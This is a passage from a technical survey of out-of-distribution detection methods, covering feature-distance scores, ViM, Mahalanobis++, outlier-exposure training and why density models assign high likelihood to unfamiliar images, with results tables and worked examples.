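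Models that write text have no fixed classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) fits one Gaussian to the model's features for the training inputs and another to its features for the correct outputs, and extends the relative distance to both inputs and outputs. *Rainproof* (2022) points out that the features of text generators can form several clusters, while a single Gaussian has only one centre. Its mean may lie between the clusters, where there are few training examples, so an unusual sentence can be closer to it than an ordinary one.

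### Neighbours instead of Gaussians

Sun and colleagues avoided assumptions about shape altogether. They stored the features of all the training images and scored a new image by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among them. Nearest neighbours had failed on raw pixels, but a trained network places images with similar content close together. It proved essential to divide each feature vector by its length first:

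$$z = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}, \qquad s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the k-th nearest stored vector. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. The method needs more storage than a set of means and one matrix, but fast search software can find neighbours in milliseconds even among billions of images.

The next table compares the FPR95 of the two distances for the same ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10.

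| OOD images | Mahalanobis | k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| iSUN | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| LSUN, cropped | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| Places365 | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average | 37.9% | 29.2% |

Nearest-neighbour distance had the better average, but Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five datasets. Its average was worse because it failed on the other two, both of which contain photographs of scenes. The case for nearest-neighbour distance is therefore that it fails less badly.

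Improving the features helped both methods more than changing the distance did. Sun and colleagues retrained the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away. The average FPR95 fell to 11.1% with nearest-neighbour distance and 16.5% with Mahalanobis distance. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the figures were 38.8% and 45.5%.

### ViM and the leftover part of the features

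Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, observed that some OOD images are easy to identify from the features and hard to identify from the logits, while for others the opposite is true. Their detector, virtual-logit matching, combines the two. *In or Out?* (2023) sets out the calculation:

1. Find the principal space, made up of the few directions in which the training features vary most.
2. Remove from an image's features the part that lies in this space, and measure the length r(x) of what is left, called the residual.
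3. Multiply r(x) by a constant α, chosen so that the result has the same average over the training images as their largest logit.
4. Add α r(x) to the list of logits as an extra, "virtual" class and apply the softmax. A high probability for the virtual class marks the image as OOD.

Like OpenMax, ViM gives the network an output for unknown inputs, but it computes that output from feature directions that may have little effect on the logits. These directions also have low variance, and Kamoi and Kobayashi found directions of this kind very useful for detecting images of house numbers.

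The score has a simple relation to the energy score. The probability of the virtual class is

$$p_0 = \frac{e^{\alpha r(x)}}{e^{\alpha r(x)} + \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s_{\text{energy}}(x) - \alpha r(x)}},$$

so ViM ranks images by their energy score minus the scaled residual. An image with logits of 10, 7 and 7 has an energy score of 10.09. If its virtual logit is 8, the virtual class gets a probability of 11%. If the residual is half as long again, the virtual logit is 12 and the probability is 87%, even though the network's ordinary logits are the same.

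### Correcting for the length of the features

By the 2020s, the Mahalanobis distance was among the best detectors for some ImageNet networks and among the weaker ones for others. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports results on NINCO, a set of OOD images that people have checked to exclude objects from ImageNet's classes. The distance had an FPR95 of 31.3% with one vision transformer and 58.2% with SwinV2, a network that classified ImageNet more accurately.

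They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. In many dimensions, vectors drawn from a Gaussian have lengths within a narrow range. For example, a vector of 1,024 independent values with a standard deviation of 1 has a length of about 32, varying by only about 2%. SwinV2 also has 1,024 features, but their lengths varied far more than expected under a Gaussian, both within classes and between them. In the transformer on which the distance worked well, the lengths were roughly as expected.

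This matters because short vectors look familiar. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$d_c^2 = h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h - 2\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c.$$

When h is very short, the first two terms almost vanish, and the distance barely depends on h's direction. If some class has a mean close to the origin, every short vector is close to that class. In SwinV2, images with short features got high detection scores whether they were ID or OOD. A plain black image, for example, activates few features and so produces a short vector.

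Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. It requires no retraining or OOD data. This brought the features closer to a Gaussian and made the classes' spreads more alike, so the shared covariance fitted better. On NINCO, SwinV2's FPR95 fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same as the transformer's.

Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks on five OOD datasets, which also allows a comparison with most of the method's other descendants.

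| Score | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Energy | 53.0% |
| MSP | 52.7% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| ViM | 41.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |

Before normalisation, the plain distance, the relative distance and ViM performed almost equally well. Normalising the features improved the plain distance so much that subtracting a background distance no longer helped on average. The k-nearest-neighbour score also uses normalised features but did much worse, so the covariance matrix adds a benefit beyond correcting for feature length.

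The results varied widely between networks. The FPR95 of one ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Three of the 44 networks got slightly worse, including two transformers trained with the same recipe as the one that had done well on NINCO. The feature lengths of these two were already well behaved, and the larger one's FPR95 rose from 21.0% to 23.9%.

Normalising also fixed failures on simple synthetic images. Müller and Hein tested 17 kinds of noise and plain patterns, and counted a kind as a failure if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images. Across three networks, the plain distance failed on 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 kinds, while Mahalanobis++ failed on none.

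In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) take this history as a sign that the distance had failed on large networks because of the geometry of their raw features, not because the principle was wrong. *MahaVar* (2026) extends Mahalanobis++ by using the distances to all the classes instead of only the smallest. The nearest class tends to be much closer than the rest, and how much closer it is helps to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

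## Does training on outliers help?

The ordinary classification loss uses only training images and their labels, so it doesn't ensure that unfamiliar images get low scores. In 2017 and 2018, three teams changed the training instead of the score. Two of them trained the classifier to assign roughly equal probabilities to all its classes when given examples from outside them. The third added an output that estimates how likely the classifier is to be right. The earlier abnormality module had learned from distorted inputs, but it left the classifier unchanged.

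### Generating outliers near the classes

Shortly before the same team published the Mahalanobis detector, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, added a second term to the classification loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p(x'))\right].$$

The first term is the usual loss for a training image x with label y. The second term applies to outliers x′. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution u and the network's class probabilities, and it is zero when the network gives every class the same probability. The number β sets the balance between the two terms.

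This loss needs outliers to train on, and its effect depends on where they lie. Lee and colleagues illustrated this with two classes of points inside a square 100 units wide. After training with 100 outliers spread over the whole square, the network still made confident predictions well outside the classes. When the 100 outliers came from a central square 40 units wide, and so were about six times as dense, it made confident predictions only close to the labelled points. More outliers could presumably have fixed the first case too, but the space of possible images is far too large to fill.

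The team therefore generated outliers near the edges of the classes with a generative adversarial network. Like the generator in Generative OpenMax, theirs had to fool a second network, the discriminator, but it also had to produce images on which the classifier's prediction was flat. The first goal keeps the images near the training data, and the second keeps them out of regions where the classifier is confident. Training repeats three steps:

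1. Update the discriminator to tell generated images from training images.
2. Update the generator to fool the discriminator and to get flat predictions from the classifier.
3. Update the classifier to label the training images correctly and to give flat predictions on the generated ones.

The table shows the share of LSUN scenes that the MSP caught when it accepted 95% of ID images.

| Training data | Outliers used in training | LSUN scenes caught |
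|---|---|---|
| SVHN | None | 46.3% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 100.0% |
| SVHN | Generated | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Generated | 39.1% |

A house-number (SVHN) classifier trained with photographs of animals and vehicles as outliers could reject scenes, but a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as outliers could not. The CIFAR-10 classifier detected 99.8% of new SVHN images but fewer LSUN scenes than a network trained without outliers. Using generated images as outliers helped more, though the network still missed three in five scenes. It was also a weak classifier, with about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues tuned β, the batch size and the learning rate on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, which gave their method the same advantage as ODIN.

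### Learning confidence from hints

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, avoided outliers altogether. They gave the classifier a second output c, a number between 0 and 1, alongside its class probabilities. During training, c controls how much of the correct answer to mix into the prediction. If the network gives the correct class a probability of $p_y$, the adjusted probability and the loss are

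$$p'_y = c\,p_y + (1-c), \qquad L = -\log p'_y - \lambda \log c.$$

If c = 1, there is no hint and the loss is the ordinary one. A value of c near 0 almost replaces the prediction with the correct answer, but makes the penalty −log c very large.

For example, take λ = 1 and an image whose correct class has a probability of 10%. Without a hint the loss is 2.30. With c = 0.56 the adjusted probability is 50%, and the loss is 0.69 for the prediction plus 0.59 for the hint, or 1.28 in total. This is the best available trade. Setting the derivative of L to zero gives

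$$c^* = \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-p_y)},$$

or c* = 1 if the formula exceeds 1. With λ = 1, a hint therefore pays only when the correct class has a probability below 50%.

The network computes c from the image's features without access to the label, so to lower the loss it has to learn which features tend to accompany mistakes. It learns this from the classifier's own mistakes on training images, so the method needs no outliers. As Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out, the network gets no hints at test time, and c serves as the score. Because training includes no unfamiliar images, the loss does not guarantee that c will be low for them.

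The basic version needed adjustments to work well. In early runs c drifted towards 1 for every image, so DeVries and Taylor kept changing λ during training to hold the average penalty near a budget of 0.3. They gave hints for only half of the images in each batch, because otherwise the network could rely on the hints instead of learning difficult distinctions. They also cropped, flipped and partly masked the training images, because a large network can otherwise learn to classify every training image correctly, which leaves it no mistakes to learn from.

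Their main OOD test combined images from TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, using c instead of the MSP lowered the FPR95 from 40.9% to 28.9% for a DenseNet and from 41.6% to 19.2% for VGG, an older design. They then added a version of ODIN's pixel step that raises c. With this step, the FPR95 was lower than ODIN's on VGG (11.2% versus 20.2%) but higher on the DenseNet (16.2% versus 7.8%). The tests included no near-OOD images.

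DeVries and Taylor also tested a way to choose a threshold without OOD data. They set it to separate correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones, then used the same threshold for OOD detection. For a Wide ResNet, the average of the two error rates rose only from 9.7% with a threshold chosen on real OOD images to 10.6% with this one.

### Outlier Exposure

In December 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the generator with large public datasets. Their method, Outlier Exposure, takes a trained classifier and fine-tunes it with the loss

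$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[H(u,p(x'))\right], \qquad H(u,p) = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\log p_i.$$

H is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction. It equals the divergence that Lee and colleagues used plus the constant log C, so the two losses have the same gradient.

Suppose the classifier outputs probabilities of 1% for cat, 1% for dog and 98% for truck on an outlier. Then H = −(log 0.01 + log 0.01 + log 0.98)/3, which is about 3.08. The lowest possible value of H is log 3, or about 1.10, which occurs when the prediction is flat, with one third for each class. The derivative of H with respect to logit i is $p_i - 1/C$, so a small training step here changes the cat, dog and truck logits in the proportions +0.32, +0.32 and −0.65. The change shrinks to zero as the prediction becomes flat.

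Writing H in terms of the logits gives

$$H(u,p) = \log\sum_{j} e^{f_j} - \bar f,$$

which is the energy score minus the mean logit. H can also serve as a detection score, since it is higher for confident predictions. After fine-tuning, it worked better than the MSP, especially with many classes. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this partly to the training itself, which flattens the whole prediction and not just its largest value.

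They set the weight λ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They chose these values without looking at the test datasets, using uniform noise and deliberately corrupted ID images, such as pictures cut into 16 squares that were then shuffled. They trained most image networks for ten more passes through the training data and text networks for two more.

The team took outliers for the SVHN and CIFAR networks from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 × 32 pictures from the web. Outliers for the Tiny ImageNet and Places365 networks came from ImageNet-22K, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. The text classifiers' outliers were sentences from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

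The next table gives the image results, averaged over several OOD datasets. FPR95 here is the reversed version, the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images.

| Training data | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, with Outlier Exposure | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
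| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

The gains on text were just as large. The AUROC rose from 82.7% to 97.7% for newsgroup messages, from 82.1% to 99.3% for a set of questions sorted by topic, and from 61.6% to 89.3% for film reviews.

Fine-tuning barely affected classification, raising the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training a network with outliers from the start did better, with an error rate of 4.26% and an FPR95 of 6.15%, but took longer. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried adding a "reject" class for the outliers. This method also improved with exposure to outliers, but it did not work as well as training the network to spread its predictions for outliers evenly over the known classes. They applied the same idea to density models with a different loss.

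### Noise, generated images and real photographs

Training on some kinds of outliers didn't help. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to training images, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other outliers.

They also retested the two earlier methods using each team's released code. For generated outliers, they kept the default settings and tested a single network on every OOD dataset. They then fine-tuned the resulting networks with real outliers. The figures are average AUROCs.

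| Training data | Method | MSP | With the method | With real outliers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Generated outliers | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Generated outliers | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence output | 84.4% | 86.9% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Confidence output | 77.6% | 81.2% | 85.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Confidence output | 65.3% | 63.4% | 90.6% |

Without tuning on the test datasets, generated outliers gave only a small gain in AUROC. On CIFAR-10 they worsened the FPR95 from 32.3% to 37.3%, while real outliers lowered it to 11.8%. The comparison favors real outliers in one respect, because the networks trained on them learned from a huge collection of photographs that the other two methods never used. But the generators of the time couldn't make reliable Tiny ImageNet pictures or text at all, and downloading a dataset was easy.

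The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 network trained with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers reached an average AUPR of 78.5%. Thirty classes raised this to 85.1%, and further classes barely helped. Cutting the web pictures to 50,000 made almost no difference, but CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which cover only ten classes, gave a CIFAR-100 network little benefit.

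The evidence is mixed on whether outliers should closely resemble the training data. In the text experiments, making the outlier sentences more like the training data helped considerably, because a network can otherwise rely on superficial differences such as formatting. Giving extra weight to the most difficult outlier images improved detection of the hardest test images but slightly worsened detection of noise. So outliers near the class boundaries are useful, but their benefit does not extend to the whole input space, despite hopes that it would.

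### Do the training outliers give away the test?

One objection is that a network exposed to enough photographs may have already seen the kinds of image used to test it. To prevent this, Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR image from 80 Million Tiny Images and the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes from ImageNet-22K. This rules out testing on the same images, but not on similar ones. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, so thousands of pictures of the same subjects may have remained.

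Their results for individual datasets help to judge how serious the problem is.

| Training data | OOD images | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Icons and emojis | 96.4% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise with only extreme pixel values | 79.9% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | The other 800 ImageNet-1K classes | 72.8% | 97.9% |
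| Places365 | ImageNet-1K | 63.0% | 86.5% |
| Places365 | 69 new kinds of scene | 61.5% | 63.1% |

The first two rows count against the objection, because natural photographs are very unlike emojis and noise, but the two Places365 rows support it. A scene classifier exposed to ImageNet photographs became much better at rejecting other ImageNet photographs but barely improved at rejecting new kinds of scene. It had apparently learned to tell one collection from another, a risk that *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as overfitting to the covariate shift between datasets. Exposure also made almost no difference on CIFAR-100, where the CIFAR-10 test images differ only in their classes.

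The original CIFAR experiments took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. In 2020, the dataset's creators withdrew it and asked researchers to delete their copies, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found that its labels included racist and misogynistic slurs. Researchers who want to repeat the experiments responsibly therefore need a different set of outliers.

### How few outliers are enough?

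Exposure to a few random photographs can help even when they don't cover the test data. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* on a simpler task, where they treated one class, such as aeroplanes, as normal and all the other classes in the dataset as anomalies. They trained an ordinary two-class network to separate the normal images from random photographs that belonged to none of the test anomalies' classes. On a set of 30 ImageNet classes, 64 random photographs were enough to beat the best earlier method.

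A year later, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) published a larger version of the study, *Exposing Outlier Exposure*. They needed about 256 photographs to beat the best earlier method, probably because they compared against a stronger method than the first study had. With the full outlier set, the two-class network reached an average AUROC of 97.7%, versus 91.6% for the best method without outliers.

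They also trained with a single outlier image. They used an evolutionary search to look for the best and worst image for each class, with a network trained to pull normal images towards a centre and push outliers away from it. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 77.7% with the best images and 43.3%, worse than chance, with the worst. They selected the images using test-set results, so 77.7% is not a realistic expectation in practice. The best single image worked about as well as 32 random ones.

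Ruff and colleagues suggest that training on one photograph can help so much because it contains unfamiliar patterns at many scales, from fine textures to large shapes. When they blurred the 64 outliers, removing the fine detail, performance dropped quickly.

These results weaken the objection but do not refute it, since the task was easier than OOD detection for a classifier. When Liznerski and colleagues made the normal data more varied by combining all the classes but one, they needed more outliers. Random photographs were also little help in finding defects in manufactured objects such as screws, because they contain little information about what a defect looks like. Their centre-based network scored about 70% on that task, while a specialised method scored about 99%.

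By 2022, CLIP provided another source of outside knowledge. Liznerski and colleagues used it to compare each image with the phrase "a photo of something" and with a phrase naming the normal class. This gave an AUROC of 98.5% on CIFAR-10 without any training on the task, higher than the 96.1% of the two-class network trained with outliers. Fine-tuning CLIP with outliers raised the AUROC to 99.6%.

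### Making outliers from features

Many applications have no large and varied set of outliers to train on. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the examples of translating from a less widely spoken language and detecting faulty machines by sound. Machines rarely break down, so most recordings are of working ones.

One response is to create outliers as feature vectors instead of images, so they don't have to look realistic. The VOS method fits a distribution to each class's features and samples outliers from its low-density regions, as *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* explains. This resembles the generated boundary images of 2017, but VOS searches feature space instead of pixel space. A successor to VOS does not assume that the features follow a particular distribution.

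In BootOOD, Wang and colleagues also make artificial outlier features from ID data alone. They argue that even carefully chosen real outliers may miss the fine distinctions that matter for near-OOD images, and that training the main classifier to handle many kinds of outlier can reduce its accuracy.

Other methods still start from images. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe three in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. MixOE blends training images with outliers, DivOE alters outliers to make them more informative, and Dream-OOD uses a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator, to produce realistic outlier images. Dream-OOD removes the practical obstacle that limited generators in 2017 and 2018.

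### Outlier Exposure in 2026

In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Outlier Exposure under the rules of the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. For CIFAR networks, the outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes that overlap with neither the CIFAR classes nor the test sets. For a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, they came from the other 800. The table gives AUROCs.

| Training data | OOD images | MSP | Outlier Exposure | AOE |
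|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near | 83.3% | 84.5% | 85.6% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 90.1% | 88.2% | 89.2% |

Training on outliers still gave large gains on CIFAR with a different set of outliers, but on ImageNet it barely helped with near-OOD images and made results worse on far-OOD ones. LogitNorm, which uses no outliers, reached 93.3% on the far-OOD images. The near-OOD figures for CIFAR may also be somewhat inflated, because one of the two near-OOD test sets, TinyImageNet, contains pictures from the same collection as the outliers, though from different classes.

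AOE, the new method in the table, changes the target for outliers. A school bus looks more like a truck than like a cat, and Wan and colleagues argue that a uniform target discards this information. Their target is the network's own prediction at a higher temperature. For logits of 1, 2 and 4, a temperature of 4 gives a target of about 23%, 29% and 48%, which is much flatter than the original prediction but keeps its order. The network learns the temperature during training. AOE improved on ordinary Outlier Exposure most for CIFAR-100's far-OOD images and not at all for its near-OOD ones.

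On the full ImageNet, feature distances are a stronger baseline than the MSP. Shen and colleagues compared Outlier Exposure with Mahalanobis++ and their own method, RecOE. RecOE learns one set of main directions for ID features and another for outlier features, then scores an image by how much better the ID directions reconstruct its features than the outlier directions do. This table uses the usual definition of FPR95.

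| Method | Network | Accuracy | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | Fixed, no outliers | 68.7% | 49.5% | 88.1% |
| RecOE | Fixed | 68.7% | 46.8% | 88.2% |
| Outlier Exposure | Fine-tuned with outliers | 75.9% | 61.9% | 81.6% |
| RecOE | Fine-tuned with outliers | 75.7% | 36.3% | 91.1% |

Ordinary Outlier Exposure did clearly worse than a distance that uses no outliers, even though the Outlier Exposure network was the more accurate classifier. Mahalanobis++ and the full RecOE use different networks, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between them is due to the outliers. In the first two rows, which share a network, the outliers lowered the FPR95 by less than three percentage points. Most of RecOE's advantage therefore appeared only when training also changed the features.

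That advantage came from near-OOD images, where RecOE had an FPR95 of 41.2%, compared with 71.2% for Mahalanobis++. On far-OOD images, Mahalanobis++ was slightly better. The near-OOD result needs some caution because the outliers came from a version of ImageNet-21K, which is so broad that its classes may overlap with those of near-OOD test sets. With 100 ImageNet classes as training data and 800 others as outliers, RecOE had a lower FPR95 than Outlier Exposure (63.6% versus 69.2%), but its AUROC was five percentage points worse.

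## Why can density models fail on unfamiliar images?

In 1994, Bishop proposed flagging inputs that have low density. This requires a model of the input density p(x), which can be trained on images without labels. By 2018, neural networks could model the density of whole photographs well enough to generate recognisable pictures, but several of them assigned higher density to images of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on.

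### How a network assigns a likelihood

The density that a model assigns to an image is called the image's likelihood. Training raises the average log-likelihood of the training images. An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and adds up the log-probabilities:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{d} \log p(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1}).$$

A flow-based model, such as Glow, uses an invertible function f to turn the image into a list of numbers that should follow a standard Gaussian:

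$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The last term, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

Papers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values. This is how many bits a compression program based on the model would need per value. A lower number means the model assigns the image a higher likelihood. An uncompressed image takes 8 bits per value.

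### House numbers beat the training photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images in the same format as MNIST. They then measured the likelihood each model assigned to test images from the dataset it was trained on and from a different one.

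| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.39 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.96 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.83 |

In both cases, the model gave the unfamiliar images a higher likelihood. A difference of 1.07 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-sized image. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upwards, so a few outliers did not cause the difference. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, a third kind of density model, had the same problem. Glow also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than its training data when trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, or on ImageNet. The ImageNet model gave both CIFAR datasets a slightly higher likelihood too.

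A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave SVHN's images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, but one trained on SVHN correctly gave CIFAR-10 images the lower likelihood. Stopping the CIFAR-10 model's training early would not have helped, because SVHN images had the higher likelihood throughout training. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models left the gap almost unchanged.

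The likelihood was far worse than chance as a detection score. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured an AUROC of 8.3% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with both Glow and PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. Reversing the score would fix this case, but the detector would then accept all images of random noise, because they get a very low likelihood.

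### Small variance or simple content?

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected Glow's volume term, which was higher for SVHN. They trained a version in which this term is the same for every image, and SVHN still came out ahead. For this simpler version, they could approximate the gap in average log-likelihood from the variances of the pixel values:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR-10}}[\log p] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right).$$

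The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel, summed over pixel positions. The $\alpha$ values depend on the network's weights, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian. Since every term is a square times a positive number, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the weights are.

A bell curve can give a higher average log-density to unfamiliar data than to the data it was fitted to if the unfamiliar data has a smaller variance. For example, a curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 has a log-density of −x²/2 plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, the average is −0.5 for the data it was fitted to and −0.125 for data with the same mean and a variance of 0.25. A curve fitted to the narrower data would rank the two sets correctly, which matches the fact that the failure occurs in only one direction. Making images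 greyer, which reduces their variance, also raised their likelihood in the experiments. However, the formula is a rough approximation that assumes equal means, and it covers only the simplified version of Glow.

Serrà and colleagues proposed a broader explanation, that density models favour simple images. They compared 12 datasets on models trained on CIFAR-10. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, followed by handwritten characters on empty backgrounds, and random noise had the lowest. An image's compressed PNG file size had a correlation of −0.94 with its likelihood under Glow and −0.96 under PixelCNN++. File size alone, with small files counted as familiar, gave an AUROC of 7.7% for SVHN, almost the same as the trained models' 8.3%.

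They also averaged the pixels of noise images over larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood rose at each step. This result fits both explanations, because averaging random values reduces their variance as well as making the image simpler. The plain images are better evidence. Their colours are uniformly random, so on a scale from 0 to 1 each value has a variance of about 0.083, compared with roughly 0.06 for CIFAR-10. They had the highest likelihood of all, although variance alone would have made them less likely than the training images.

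### Correcting for complexity

If simplicity inflates the likelihood, a detector can subtract it. Let b(x) be the model's bits per dimension for an image, and L(x) the bits per dimension that an ordinary lossless compression program needs. With the sign chosen so that higher means more familiar, the score of Serrà and colleagues is

$$s(x) = L(x) - b(x).$$

Suppose the compression program needs 5.0 bits to encode a CIFAR-10 photograph and the model needs 3.5, while an image of a house number needs 2.6 bits with the program and 2.4 with the model. The model assigns the house number a higher likelihood, but it uses 1.5 fewer bits than the program on the photograph and only 0.2 fewer on the house number. The corrected score therefore ranks the photograph as more familiar.

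The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, using a compression format called FLIF.

| Test images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colours | 2.4% | 100.0% | 0.6% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 95.0% | 8.3% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 62.1% | 86.3% | 62.4% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3% | 71.6% | 64.2% | 58.9% |
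| CIFAR-10 test set | 56.4% | 61.8% | 50.6% | 51.4% |

The correction solved the SVHN problem but helped much less with near-OOD images. Even Glow's 73.6% for CIFAR-100 is probably too high, because the ID scores came from images the model had trained on. The last row shows that Glow's corrected score partly separated those images from new CIFAR-10 images, which are not OOD. The choice of compression program can also matter. For Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the corrected AUROC was 99.7% with FLIF and 49.3% with JPEG2000.

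### The likelihood ratio

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made a similar correction with a second neural network. They treat an input as a mixture of background, such as the black area around a digit, and meaningful content. One model, $p_\theta$, learns from the training data. A background model, $p_{\theta_0}$, learns from copies in which typically 10% to 20% of the values have been replaced at random, which destroys most of the content but keeps the general statistics. The score is

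$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x).$$

If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels in the ratio and only the content affects the score. Using the ratio raised the AUROC from 9.5% to 93.1% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 8.9% to 99.4% for FashionMNIST against MNIST.

The main experiment used bacterial DNA. A classifier of DNA sequences will keep meeting bacteria that nobody has catalogued, and Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 80% of sequences belong to such species. They imitated this by sorting bacteria by date of discovery:

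- ten classes discovered before 2011 were in-distribution;
- 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016 served to tune the method;
- 60 classes discovered after 2016 were the OOD test data.

Each input was a DNA sequence of 250 letters (A, C, G or T), and an autoregressive network predicted each letter from those before it. The likelihood it assigned to a sequence depended heavily on the share of letters that were G or C. This share varies widely among bacteria, so a sequence from an unknown species can get a high likelihood just because of its G and C content.

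| Score | AUROC on new bacteria |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 52.5% |
| Likelihood | 62.6% |
| MSP | 63.4% |
| ODIN, adapted to DNA | 69.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | 75.5% |

The ratio was the best of the methods tested, but a quarter of its comparisons were still wrong. It did better on bacteria genetically further from the known classes (correlation 0.57). Two years later, Ren's relative Mahalanobis distance used the same idea of subtracting a background.

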